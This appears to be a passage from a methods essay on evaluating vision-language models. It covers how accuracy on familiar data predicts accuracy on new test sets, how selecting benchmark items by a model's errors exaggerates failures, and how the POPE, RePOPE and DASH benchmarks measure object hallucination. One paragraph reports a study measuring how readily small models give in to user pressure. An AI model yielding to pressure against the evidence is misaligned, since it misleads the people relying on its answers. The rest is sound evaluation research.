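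For 219 ImageNet models, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2. It also held when the test images came from a different source. Miller and colleagues tested 949 models trained on CIFAR-10 on CINIC-10 images, which have the same ten labels but came from ImageNet, and the line accounted for 99.1% of the variation. Models with old and new designs, and with more or less training, all fell on the same line.

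If five VLMs all do worse on the new kitchen photographs, it may only be because the new set is harder. A model's accuracy on one set largely predicted its accuracy on the other, so the five drops are not five independent pieces of evidence about overlap. The researcher needs to know whether the models do worse on overlapping objects than the general change in difficulty would predict.

She can use the probit scale as one way to estimate this. In her example, accuracy on the controls rose from 80% to 85%, so the new photographs seem slightly easier. If the photographs with overlap had become easier by the same amount on the probit scale, their error rate would have fallen from 60% to about 52%. It fell to 35%, which suggests that the effect of overlap is weaker in the new source. With only 100 photographs per group, however, the extra improvement could still be due to chance.

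Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from an unfamiliar hospital. Models that had trained on neither CIFAR-10 nor its replication also departed from the usual linear relationship. That matters for VLMs, which often answer benchmark questions without having trained on that benchmark. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship, so that models with higher accuracy on one set have lower accuracy on the other.

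### Do vision-language models stay on the line?

Recent tests suggest that overall accuracy predicts some VLM failures much better than others. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 CLIP-style models on ImageNet and on two benchmarks with misleading cues. In CelebA, the models classified celebrities as blonde or not, and hair colour was associated with gender. UrbanCars shows cars pasted onto backgrounds with other objects, so a country car might appear in a city street next to a traffic light. For each benchmark, the paper reported each model's accuracy on the combination of label and cues where it was least accurate.

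The rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.68 for CelebA but only 0.27 for UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet scores between 83.0% and 85.0% scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars. Differences this large are unlikely to be noise, so a model's general ability does not determine how it responds to a particular misleading cue. However, UrbanCars also has a different task from ImageNet. Models choose between two types of car instead of 1,000 kinds of object, so the correlation might have been weak even without the misleading backgrounds.

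*PRISM-VLM* (2026) tested 42 small VLMs and found that their scores for answering one question correlated closely with their scores for answering several at once (*r* = 0.95). But how readily a model gave in to a user's pressure had almost no relation to its initial accuracy (*r* = 0.19). A researcher could therefore use overall accuracy to predict failures in answering several questions at once, but would have to measure giving in to pressure separately.

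General ability can also make separate skills look more closely related than they are. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.49 between tests of different visual skills, mostly across 39 models. After the researchers subtracted each model's average score, the correlation fell to −0.06. Part of this fall is automatic, because a model that is above its own average on one skill must be below it on another, but the result does suggest that much of the original correlation came from some models being better at everything. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), which covers fine-tuned text-only language models, similarly controls for performance on the training task. The remaining correlations between pairs of new test sets were sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so success on one external set did not reliably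 predict success on another.

Some evidence suggests that VLMs with nearly equal accuracy can differ in how well they generalise. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares models whose accuracy is within one percentage point of each other. Those whose intermediate steps relied more on the right visual evidence lost 4 to 7% less on unfamiliar data. The paper's term for this link, a "behavioral law", is too strong for a main analysis of eight models. The analysis has 24 data points, but they come from testing the same eight models on three benchmarks, so they are not independent.

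A linear relationship between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on a whole external test set can also hide a failure in part of that set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied image and text classifiers rather than VLMs in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They searched external sets for groups of items on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. For chest X-rays from a new source, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over the whole set but −0.60 for a group of 55,000 images, about three-quarters of the total. The correlation stayed positive in random groups. It was near zero for the items that models most often got wrong, so difficulty or bad labels alone do not explain the reversal.

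Salaudeen and colleagues chose these groups for their negative correlations, so the −0.60 is not an estimate of the correlation in a typical group. They did confirm the pattern on models they had not used to choose the groups. This pattern gives the kitchen researcher a reason to report results on photographs with overlapping objects separately. If only a tenth of her external set shows overlapping objects, each new VLM could score higher overall while counting overlapping mugs less accurately.

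### Four possible outcomes

Once she has the excess and its interval for each source, she could see any of four patterns. Each is compatible with overlap causing miscounts, but also with some other explanation.

| Where the excess appears | If overlap does cause miscounts | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets | The effect occurs in both sources | Both sets share a flaw, such as confusing questions about overlapping objects |
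| Original only | The external set is too small, or its photographs too easy, to show the effect | COCO's clutter or wrong labels produced the original excess |
| External only | The VLM had memorised COCO answers, which hid the effect | The external labels contain more mistakes for overlapping objects than for controls |
| Neither set | Nearly all the items are too easy or too hard, so both groups get similar scores | The original errors reflected general difficulty, which nobody had checked with controls |

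If the excess appears in both sets, the next step is to change whatever they still share. Someone else could write the questions, or she could photograph the same six mugs overlapping and then standing apart. If the excess persists after these changes, a shared flaw is a much less likely explanation.

An excess that appears only in COCO is the easiest result to overinterpret. Before attributing the failure to COCO, the researcher should check that the interval for the external benchmark excludes an excess large enough to matter. She should also compare the two excesses directly, because one can be significant and the other not, even when chance could easily explain the difference between them.

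An excess only in the external set may also mean that the new objects are unfamiliar. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that CLIP is more accurate on concepts that appear often in its training data. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues sorted artificial test items by whether the model had seen the same pairings in training, and found lower accuracy on the unseen pairings. A VLM might therefore count mugs on a rack correctly but miscount ladles in a jar because it has rarely seen ladles in jars. Controls with the same ladles laid out separately would show whether it can count ladles at all, but separating the effect of overlap from that of an unusual combination would also require familiar objects in jars.

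The researcher may find no excess in either set, even though she started with 80 errors on COCO, because an excess requires a higher error rate with overlap than without it. If the VLM miscounts in 40% of both groups, the errors are real, but overlap does not explain them. If it scores near chance or near 100% in both groups, she needs easier or harder photographs, respectively, before she can rule overlap out.

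## How choosing items by model errors exaggerates a failure

Finding enough photographs of overlapping mugs takes a long time, so the kitchen researcher might keep only those that the VLM miscounts. Many published benchmarks consist of items chosen this way, which tends to make a failure look worse than it is. Some of the errors happened by chance, some were correct answers marked wrong, and some reflect quirks of the model used to choose the items.

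### Errors that were bad luck

A VLM that chooses its words partly at random might have a 10% chance of miscounting the objects in any one of 10,000 equally hard photographs. It would miscount in about 1,000 of them. If a researcher makes a test set from those photographs, the VLM's accuracy on the set is 0% at the moment of selection. When she runs the VLM on the set again, it gets about 900 right, because these photographs were never harder than the rest.

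Real photographs vary in difficulty, so a second run usually gives a result somewhere between these extremes. Let *p* be the chance of an error on a given item, *p̄* its average over the whole pool, and Var(*p*) how much it varies between items. Among items that the VLM got wrong once, the expected error rate on a second run is

*p̄* + Var(*p*)/*p̄*.

Suppose the VLM always miscounts 500 of the 10,000 photographs and has about a 5.3% chance of miscounting each of the others. It still makes about 1,000 errors on the first run. On a second run over those 1,000 photographs, it repeats the 500 certain errors and about 26 of the others, for an error rate of 53%. That is a fair estimate for these photographs because the second run removes the effect of selecting chance errors. But the VLM's error rate on the pool is still 10%, because it always miscounts about half of the selected photographs and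 only 5% of the pool.

If a VLM always gives its most likely answer, a second run will repeat the first, but its errors can still depend on incidental details such as the wording of the question. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) collected images that led a VLM to answer "yes" when asked whether it could see an object that was absent. They then tried 11 wordings of the question. PaliGemma, which had originally said "yes" to every image in its set, said "yes" 71.6% of the time on average across these wordings, and only 31% of the time when the question was "Is [the object] in the image?" PaliGemma had been trained on questions much like that one, so the 31% is an extreme case. Two versions of LLaVA-NeXT averaged 82% and 79% on their own sets.

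### The same bias in ImageNetV2

Choosing items by a noisy measurement can distort a result even when no model takes part in the choice. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built ImageNetV2, a replication of ImageNet's test images. To make the new photographs as easy to recognise as the old ones, they had about ten workers judge whether each old and new photograph showed the named object, then picked new photographs whose share of "yes" answers matched that of the originals. Models still scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set.

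Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of this drop to the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people in general would say "yes", and the best correction for luck depends on the pool that the photograph came from. In simplified form, the corrected estimate is

(*wm* + *nf*)/(*w* + *n*),

where *f* is the share of the *n* workers who said "yes", *m* is the average share for the pool, and *w* is larger when the photographs in the pool are more alike.

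Suppose two photographs each got a "yes" from eight workers out of ten, and *w* is 10. The corrected estimate is 0.75 for a photograph from a pool with an average of 0.7, but 0.60 for one from a pool with an average of 0.4, because chance probably raised the second photograph's score more. The candidates for ImageNetV2 came from a poorer pool than the original ImageNet photographs, so matching the observed shares produced a set that was actually less clear than the original.

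Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgements and corrected for this bias. Only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, so roughly 70% of the apparent failure to generalise came from how the photographs were chosen.

The kitchen researcher could make the same mistake with her matched controls if she pairs overlap photographs with controls that a friend rated equally hard. If overlap photographs are harder on average, those rated "medium" are probably a little harder than the controls rated "medium", so her excess failure rate will be too high. She can reduce the bias by averaging ratings from several people.

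### Right answers marked wrong

Suppose instead that 200 of the 10,000 photographs have a wrong label, and that the VLM counts the mugs in all 200 correctly. Each of these correct answers is scored as an error. If the VLM also miscounts 5% of the other 9,800 photographs, it makes 490 real errors, which brings the apparent errors to 690. Wrong labels affect 2% of the pool but account for 200/690, or 29%, of the apparent errors.

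The share of apparent errors caused by wrong labels rises as models improve. It would be 9% for a model with a real error rate of 20%, and 67% for a model with a rate of 1%. A set built from a very good model's apparent failures would therefore consist mostly of labelling mistakes.

Augustin and colleagues found something close to this in POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is present. They inspected by eye 137 items for which PaliGemma had answered "yes" and the COCO label said "no". The object was in the picture in 25.5% of them, and another 22.6% were ambiguous, so only about 71 of the 137 were clear model errors. The check covered one model and one kind of error, so it does not measure the share of wrong labels across POPE, which is probably much lower.

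They ran the same check on 3,800 of the images that their own search had found for PaliGemma. Only 5.2% contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous, even though this search also keeps images that PaliGemma gets wrong. The rates were lower because a separate object detector, set to be very sensitive, had first removed any image it flagged as possibly containing the object. A check that doesn't depend on the tested model can therefore remove many of the false errors before selection begins.

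### Sets that single out one model

Suppose three VLMs, A, B and C, each miscount 1,000 of the 10,000 photographs, and the researcher builds a set from the photographs that A miscounts. B's errors are independent of A's, so B miscounts about 100 of the photographs in the set. C is closely related to A and shares 600 of its errors. The three models are equally accurate on the full pool, but on this set A scores 0%, C scores 40% and B scores 90%. This example assumes that all the errors are stable, so the differences would persist on a second run.

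Most of the direct evidence comes from language models. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied a filter called AFLite. A model first turns each item into a vector. AFLite then trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the data, has them predict the answers to the remaining items from the vectors, and removes the items they most reliably get right. It repeats this until few predictable items are left. One of the datasets was SNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers filtered it with three different models, then trained and tested new models on what remained. The table gives accuracy in percent.

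| Tested | Original SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| Humans | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

Every filter made the task harder for every model, including models not used for that filtering. But the choice of filter affects the comparison between models. RoBERTa leads BERT by 1.3 points on the original data, 9.6 points on the data filtered with BERT, and 5.6 points on the data filtered with RoBERTa.

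Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this more thoroughly in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used 18 language models as filters on the evaluation items of four datasets, then ranked all 18 on each filtered set. The ranking changed with the filter. Most models score between 80% and 90% on MNLI, a task like SNLI, but after filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45% (chance is 33%). With so many models in such a narrow range, a few answers could move a model several places, so some of the changes in ranking were probably noise.

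Almost all the models used for filtering fell in rank on the sets they had filtered, usually by several places, and none rose. Noise does not easily explain this, because models near the bottom would often have risen if the reshuffling had been random. The evaluated model was also never the exact copy used for filtering. The two shared pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text) but were trained separately on the task, so models can share errors just because they had the same pretraining.

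Phang and colleagues also looked at ANLI, a dataset whose items people wrote to fool a particular model. On the two rounds written against RoBERTa-Large, most models scored near chance, but a newly trained RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. This fits the same explanation, though only two of the tested models had been targets in such datasets.

For VLMs, the evidence is more mixed. On images that DASH had found for PaliGemma by searching with text, eight other VLMs reported the absent object between 9% and 60% of the time, compared with 100% for PaliGemma by construction, so much of the failure does not carry over. But it did not carry over especially strongly between closely related models. Images found for LLaVA-NeXT with the Mistral language model fooled the Vicuna version of LLaVA-NeXT 67% of the time, compared with 49% for PaliGemma's images. For the unrelated Qwen2-VL-7B, the figures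 were 25% and 18%, which is about the same proportional increase, so the Mistral images may just have been more misleading for all models.

The *NaturalBench* results fit the idea of shared weaknesses better. LLaVA-NeXT has a CLIP image encoder, and choosing pairs that CLIP-like models confuse lowered its performance about twice as much as GPT-4o's.

### Is filtering worth it?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that items on which current models fail are neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. Filtering can remove whole skills from a test if the filtering model handles them well, even though a good model still needs them. It also rewards models for differing from the filtering model. In the example above, Model B beats A by 90 points although it counts no better, and a developer could exploit this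 by avoiding the filtering model's training data. Bowman and Dahl add in a footnote that, for any model with a test error above zero, a benchmark could be built entirely from that model's errors.

The argument for filtering is that easy items in ordinary benchmarks often contain accidental clues to the answer. Nobody can list all these clues in advance, but an automatic filter does not need a list. Le Bras and colleagues found that models trained on filtered SNLI did better on HANS, a separately built test of sentences for which simple word-matching gives the wrong answer. Accuracy on the three parts of HANS rose from 88% to 94%, from 28% to 46%, and from 22% to 39%, although the filtered training set was only a third of the size.

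Filtering can also leave a more varied set of images. In ImageNet, it removed many near-identical views of monarch butterflies and chickadees and kept images such as a cocoon and birds in unusual poses. The best image classifier's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 63.5%. When trained on a random subset of ImageNet the same size as the filtered training data, it scored 78.8%, so the smaller training set explains only part of the drop.

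Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) described ImageNet-A in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. It is a collection of unedited photographs that the classifier ResNet-50 got wrong. DenseNet-121, a classifier with a different design, scored about 2% on them, and Le Bras and colleagues report 20.6% for EfficientNet-B7, which scores 84.4% on ordinary ImageNet. Errors that recur in such different models cannot all be due to chance or quirks of ResNet-50.

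Another argument for filtering is that it costs less. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as much data as detecting one from 80% to 81%, and that having ten people label each of 500,000 sentence pairs would cost over a million dollars. They consider a trustworthy measurement worth the expense. A team that wants to find weaknesses, and doesn't need to know how common they are, can find many more on the same budget by filtering.

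Filtering also leaves a higher share of doubtful items. Five people had labelled each evaluation item in SNLI and MNLI, and Phang and colleagues found that the stronger the filtering model, the less the labellers agreed on the remaining items. Low agreement may mean that an item is hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the agreement figures do not distinguish between these causes. Human accuracy on SNLI also fell by 10 points after filtering with RoBERTa, as the table above shows. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have removed items that were easy for legitimate reasons.

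The disagreement is largely about what a benchmark is for. ImageNet-A is suitable for a researcher who wants to know whether a model still fails on any photographs. But an external test has to estimate how often a model fails when a property is present, which requires counting its successes too. Filtering by model errors would remove every photograph in which the VLM counted overlapping mugs correctly, and these are the main evidence against the researcher's hypothesis.

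### Limiting the exaggeration

The simplest remedy is to report how much of the pool the filter kept. Suppose the researcher screens 1,000 photographs with overlap and 1,000 controls, and the VLM miscounts 350 of the first group and 150 of the second. If she keeps only the errors, both groups have an error rate of 100% and the excess is zero. If she filters the overlap photographs but not the controls, the excess is 85 points. The correct excess is 20 points, the difference between the shares she kept from each group (35% and 15%). Wrong labels can still affect these shares, but selection bias doesn't.

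If she publishes a filtered set, she should leave the filtering model out of the main results and test a range of other models. Phang and colleagues recommend this, and suggest that combining several filtering models might spread the penalty more evenly. They note that combining filters would not fix doubtful labels, because every strong filter they tried favoured items with low agreement.

Before she reports a result, she should also rerun the filtering model with new random choices or a reworded question, then include in the report how many of the errors recurred. Someone who can't see the model's answers should relabel every item she keeps. If she wants to correct the model's measured accuracy on the whole pool, that person should also relabel a sample of the apparent successes.

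Another option is to select examples without using a model's errors. Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues (2024) built *CoverBench*, a test in which language models decide whether a claim follows from a document. They began with about 7,000 examples and wanted difficult ones, but realised that selecting models' mistakes would also select examples with wrong labels. Instead, they looked for examples on which two models disagreed. Because there are only two possible answers, one model must be right and the other wrong. The selection therefore doesn't use the label, and a wrong label doesn't make an example more likely to be chosen. Ambiguous examples might still be more likely to be chosen, since ambiguity can cause both disagreement and labelling mistakes.

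They also gave models the claim without the document and looked for examples that at least two of them got wrong. Such a model can only guess or rely on memory, so an error is weak evidence that the label is wrong. If it guesses the true answer from the claim 60% of the time and 2% of the labels are wrong, it will appear to fail on 40% of the correctly labelled examples and 60% of the wrongly labelled ones. Wrong labels then make up 3% of its apparent errors, which is barely above the 2% among all examples and far below the 29% in the earlier calculation.

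The final set has 733 examples, about a tenth of the pool. Jacovi and colleagues found that models scored 3 to 7 points lower on it than on a random subset, which is a direct estimate of how much difficulty the selection added. They also checked the labels of ten random examples from each source dataset and found at most one error in each sample, though samples that small could miss a moderate error rate.

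With this method, the scores of the models used to select the items are still unusable. When two models disagree on a two-way question, one is right and the other wrong, so their average accuracy is 50% however good they are. Jacovi and colleagues therefore mark the scores of all the models used to build the benchmark as unreliable.

### SABRE and its filtering model

*SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a VLM benchmark, shows how much these precautions matter. It describes an automated way to produce difficult tests. GPT-5.4 writes specifications from a designer's instructions, and image generators make or edit the pictures. Gemini 3.5 Flash then attempts the questions, and the system discards those it answers correctly. People review the rest, correct the questions and answers, and repair faulty images.

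The main benchmark, SABRE-Prior, tests whether VLMs answer from the image or from prior expectations. It has four parts with 100 cases each. In Context, an editing model replaces an ordinary object in a busy scene with an unexpected one, such as a roll of tape with a bagel. In Texture, it gives an object an odd material. Each case in these two parts has four yes/no questions about the original and edited images, and a model must get all four right. In Attribute, the model must count unusual features, such as the legs of a five-legged chair. In Language, the questions are about things the picture does not show, such as the contents of a closed box, and the right answer is always "unknown". The table gives accuracy in percent.

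| Model | Context | Texture | Attribute | Language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 40 | 17 | 58 | 31.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7 | 52 | 17 | 17 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 | 46 | 14 | 29 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 52 | 26 | 11 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 28 | 20 | 23 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 4 | 28 | 16 | 23 | 17.8 |

Gemini's score on Texture is surprising because its errors were used to select the cases. If the filter kept only cases with at least one wrong answer, Gemini had failed on all of them, yet it later got 52% completely right. It also solved 26% of the Attribute cases. Lan and colleagues do not explain the change. Gemini's answers may have varied between runs, the reviewers' repairs may have made some cases easier, or the filter may have used different settings.

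Their estimate of production costs gives some idea of how often Gemini fails before selection. They estimate that about 50 of every 100 Context candidates get past the filter. Reviewers accept 30 of these as they are, repair and accept 10, and reject 10. Human review was therefore necessary, because two in five of the apparent failures had something wrong with them.

If the 50 candidates that Gemini solved were all valid, it solved 50 of the 90 usable ones, or 56%, compared with 0% on the published Context cases. The other models' scores on the pool are much less certain. Claude solved 10% of the published cases, or 4 of the 40 kept from each 100 candidates. Its accuracy on the 90 could be anywhere from 4% to 60%, depending on how many of the 50 discarded by the filter it would have solved. These figures are rough because the estimate is only illustrative and nobody reviewed the discarded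 candidates.

Lan and colleagues concede that Gemini's average is low partly because it was used to filter the items, but they note that the five models not used for filtering also scored below 32%. This is good evidence that the failures are not peculiar to Gemini. It doesn't show how common the failures are, because removing items that one strong model answers correctly will also remove many that other strong models would answer correctly.

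The SABRE paper also compares Gemini's 22.3% with its scores of 60% to 90% on five older benchmarks, and takes the gap as a sign that SABRE exposes weaknesses the others miss. But Gemini was not used to filter those benchmarks, and several have more lenient scoring, so much of the gap could come from how the items were filtered and scored. In a control with edited real photographs, Gemini counted correctly in 6 of 20, or 30%, close to its 26% on the generated images. But with 20 items, the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 54%, and Gemini was the only model tested.

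The most useful addition would be a random sample of candidates, drawn before the filter and given the same human review. Scoring all six models on this sample would show how often each one fails on such images, and comparing these scores with those on the published set would show how much of the difficulty came from the filter.

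## How a benchmark can hide a failure: object hallucination

Choosing items by model errors makes a failure look worse than it is, but a benchmark can also make a failure look milder by leaving out the images that trigger it. This may be the case for false-positive hallucination, in which a VLM reports an object that is not in the image. Three open models wrongly answered "yes" to about 4% of questions about absent objects on POPE, the usual benchmark for this error, but to more than half on DASH-B, a set of web images published in 2025.

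### Questions about 80 kinds of object

In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) first had VLMs describe COCO photographs and measured the share of descriptions that mentioned an object missing from the picture. This share depended heavily on the instruction. For the VLM LLaVA, it was 32.7% when they asked for "a short caption" and 62.7% when they asked for "a brief description", which produced longer answers. They therefore switched to yes/no questions, which became POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation).

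POPE asks "Is there a [object] in the image?" about 500 photographs from COCO's validation set. Each photograph gets three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. COCO's annotators looked for all 80 of its object classes in every image, so POPE treats any class without a label as absent. It has three versions, which choose the absent objects differently:

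- The random version picks any three absent objects.
- The popular version picks the three that are most common in COCO as a whole.
- The adversarial version picks the three that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph. A picture of a laptop and keyboard would probably get a question about a mouse.

Li and colleagues based the second and third versions on a pattern in the models' descriptions. For four of the VLMs, between 42% and 55% of the objects they made up were among the ten most common in COCO. Much of these models' training data was built from COCO, so Li and colleagues suspected that the models had learned which objects to expect. The POPE results fit this idea. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, answered 88.7% of questions correctly in the random version, 81.4% in the popular version and 74.4% in the adversarial version.

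POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A model that always says "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. LLaVA said "yes" to nearly everything, so its F1 could hardly have changed with the wording of the question. This weakens Li and colleagues' claim that the benchmark is stable, which they supported by showing that LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% across four wordings. PaliGemma's answers, by contrast, changed a great deal with the wording, as the previous section described.

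### Extending POPE without leaving COCO

Li and colleagues also showed how to build POPE questions for photographs without labels. They used SEEM, a program that outlines and names the objects in an image, on photographs from A-OKVQA, GQA and COCO itself. The labelling method made a large difference on COCO. In the adversarial version, InstructBLIP's published scores imply that it said "yes" to about 45% of questions about absent objects with human labels and 71% with SEEM labels.

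Li and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to SEEM's finer categories. Objects that SEEM overlooked could also contribute. The adversarial version asks about the objects most likely to be in the scene, so if SEEM misses a mouse beside a keyboard, a model that correctly reports the mouse will be marked wrong.

Researchers now often run POPE on all three datasets, which gives 27,000 questions, as *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes. The photographs in all three trace back to COCO, so the extra questions do not help show whether a result depends on COCO. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) builds 9,000 similar questions from Pascal VOC, a separately compiled collection. But Pascal VOC labels only 20 kinds of object, all of which are also COCO classes. Three-quarters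 of the 9,000 questions are about absent objects, so a model that always answers "no" gets 75% of them right.

None of these sets can reveal whether a VLM sees ladles that are not there, because "ladle" is not one of the 80 classes.

### Hallucinations that POPE marked as correct

Errors in COCO's labels also hide some of the failures within POPE. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel the 500 photographs. Of the questions POPE labelled "yes", 9.3% were mislabelled and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those labelled "no". When COCO wrongly listed an object, the picture usually contained something similar, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. The objects it missed were often tiny or half hidden, like a person behind glass.

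RePOPE corrects POPE's wrong labels and drops its ambiguous questions, which changed the ranking of the 17 models tested. By average F1, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. Small changes in score could move a model many places because the top twelve models on POPE had been within 1.5 points of each other.

The mislabelled lookalikes are better evidence about hallucination than the ranking is. For about 140 questions, POPE's answer was "yes" but the object was absent, so a model that reported a motorcycle when shown a scooter was marked correct. After the correction, the number of false positives in the random version rose from 24 to 49 for Ovis2-4B, and from 60 to 111 for InternVL2.5-26B. Ovis2-4B must therefore have said "yes" to at least 25 of the 140 lookalikes, or 18%, compared with 1.6% of the randomly chosen absent objects. InternVL2.5-26B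 said "yes" to at least 36% of the lookalikes and 4% of the randomly chosen objects.

So POPE already contained some of the photographs that expose the failure. These 140 questions are useful evidence because no VLM's errors influenced their selection. But they are unusually confusing, since they misled COCO's annotators too. A VLM trained on COCO may also have learned from the annotators to call a scooter a motorcycle, in which case it is repeating a wrong label rather than inventing an object.

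Wrong labels also make POPE count correct answers as errors, as Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein's check of 137 POPE items had suggested. *SpecLook* (2026), which describes a method for letting a VLM answer after a single look at an image, reports that POPE marked 234 of these single-look answers wrong. Under RePOPE's labels, 137 of the 234 were right, 41 concerned ambiguous questions, and 56 were real errors. On questions this easy, POPE's error count reflects mistakes in COCO's labels as much as mistakes by the model. Neuhaus and Hein found that many models still score above 90% on both present and absent objects after the correction, and they recommend adding a harder set, such as DASH-B.

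### How DASH searches the web

DASH-B comes from a search method called DASH (Detection and Assessment of Systematic Hallucinations). Given a VLM and the name of an object, DASH looks for real images that do not contain the object but lead the VLM to say they do. It works in five steps.

1. It prepares queries. In one version, these are text descriptions of scenes in which a VLM might imagine the object. For a ladle, "a pot of soup on a stove" would be a reasonable guess. In the other version, the queries are artificial images that DASH has optimised to fool the VLM.
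2. It retrieves the images closest to each query from ReLAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion images from the web.
3. An object detector, which is a separate model, checks each image for the object. DASH keeps the image only if the detector finds nothing and the VLM says "yes".
4. It searches ReLAION-5B again for images similar to the ones it has kept, and applies the same two checks.
5. It groups the results into clusters of similar images, using a measure of visual similarity called DreamSim.

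To optimise an artificial image *x* for an object *o*, DASH adjusts the input to an image generator so as to minimise the sum of two loss terms:

−log *p*(VLM says "yes" | *x*, *o*) − log(1 − *p*(detector finds *o* | *x*)).

The first term is small when the VLM is confident that the object is present, and the second is small when the detector is confident that it is absent. Without the second term, the easiest way to make a VLM report a ladle would be to draw one. Suppose the VLM answers "yes" to a picture of a ladle with probability 0.99, and the detector finds the ladle with probability 0.95. The two terms are then 0.01 and 3.00. For a picture of a soup pot with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, they are 0.11 and 0.05. The total is about 3.0 for the ladle and 0.16 for the soup pot, so the optimisation would move towards the soup pot.

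The artificial images serve only as queries, and the results contain only real images. This guards against the objection that a VLM might fail on optimised inputs only because they look unlike photographs. Optimised images can also lead to cues that nobody would have thought to put in a text query.

The clusters help distinguish a systematic error from a one-off accident, because fifty similar images that all cause a false "yes" probably share some cue. If they all show soup pots, the kitchen researcher can write a content rule, such as "a pot of soup with no ladle in view", and test the VLM on new photographs that fit it.

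Augustin and colleagues ran DASH on PaliGemma and on two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, one built on the language model Vicuna and the other on Mistral. For 380 object classes, they found over 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. That averages about 17 clusters per model and object, and about 50 images per cluster. About 5% of the images in a sample they checked by eye did contain the object, so labelling errors cannot account for much of the total.

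### Whether the images fool other models

The VLM used in a DASH search fails on all the resulting images by construction, so the errors of other models are more informative. Other VLMs also reported the absent object in between 11% of these images, for Llama 3.2-VL, and about 60%, for one model with a CLIP image encoder. No benchmark is exactly comparable, but none of the 17 models in *RePOPE* had a false-positive rate above about 7% in the random version of POPE, so even 11% looks high for questions about absent objects.

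A low hallucination rate does not necessarily mean that a model recognises objects better. A VLM that answered "no" to every question would never hallucinate, but it would also miss every object that was present. Augustin and colleagues therefore compared the models' false positives with their ability to detect objects that are present, and found a trade-off between the two. Llama 3.2-VL's low rate on the images may be partly due to a general tendency to answer "no".

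### From 96% to 48.6%

For DASH-B, Augustin and colleagues kept only images that fooled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL. The benchmark has 1,341 questions about absent objects and a similar number about objects that are present. They report the true negative rate, the share of questions about absent objects that a model correctly answers "no". This rate averaged about 96% on POPE and 48.6% on DASH-B across three open models. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.7% on DASH-B.

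Other models dropped even further. The next table shows seven VLMs from the bottom of the DASH-B leaderboard, which Augustin and colleagues maintain, and compares their scores there with their results in *RePOPE*. The POPE and RePOPE columns are averages over the benchmark's three versions, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Absent objects, POPE | Absent objects, RePOPE | Absent objects, DASH-B | Present objects, DASH-B |
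|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 96.9% | 96.6% | 26.4% | 97.7% |
| Ovis2-4B | 94.3% | 94.6% | 31.0% | 98.6% |
| Ovis2-1B | 90.3% | 90.9% | 35.1% | 94.0% |
| Ovis2-2B | 90.1% | 90.0% | 27.3% | 96.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 89.8% | 90.1% | 10.4% | 96.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | 89.6% | 89.6% | 30.1% | 93.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Llama) | 86.8% | 86.3% | 37.0% | 93.4% |

Correcting the labels changed the true negative rates by less than a point, because the 140 lookalikes are a small part of the total. POPE makes these models look so reliable mainly because most of its questions about absent objects are easy, not because some of its labels are wrong.

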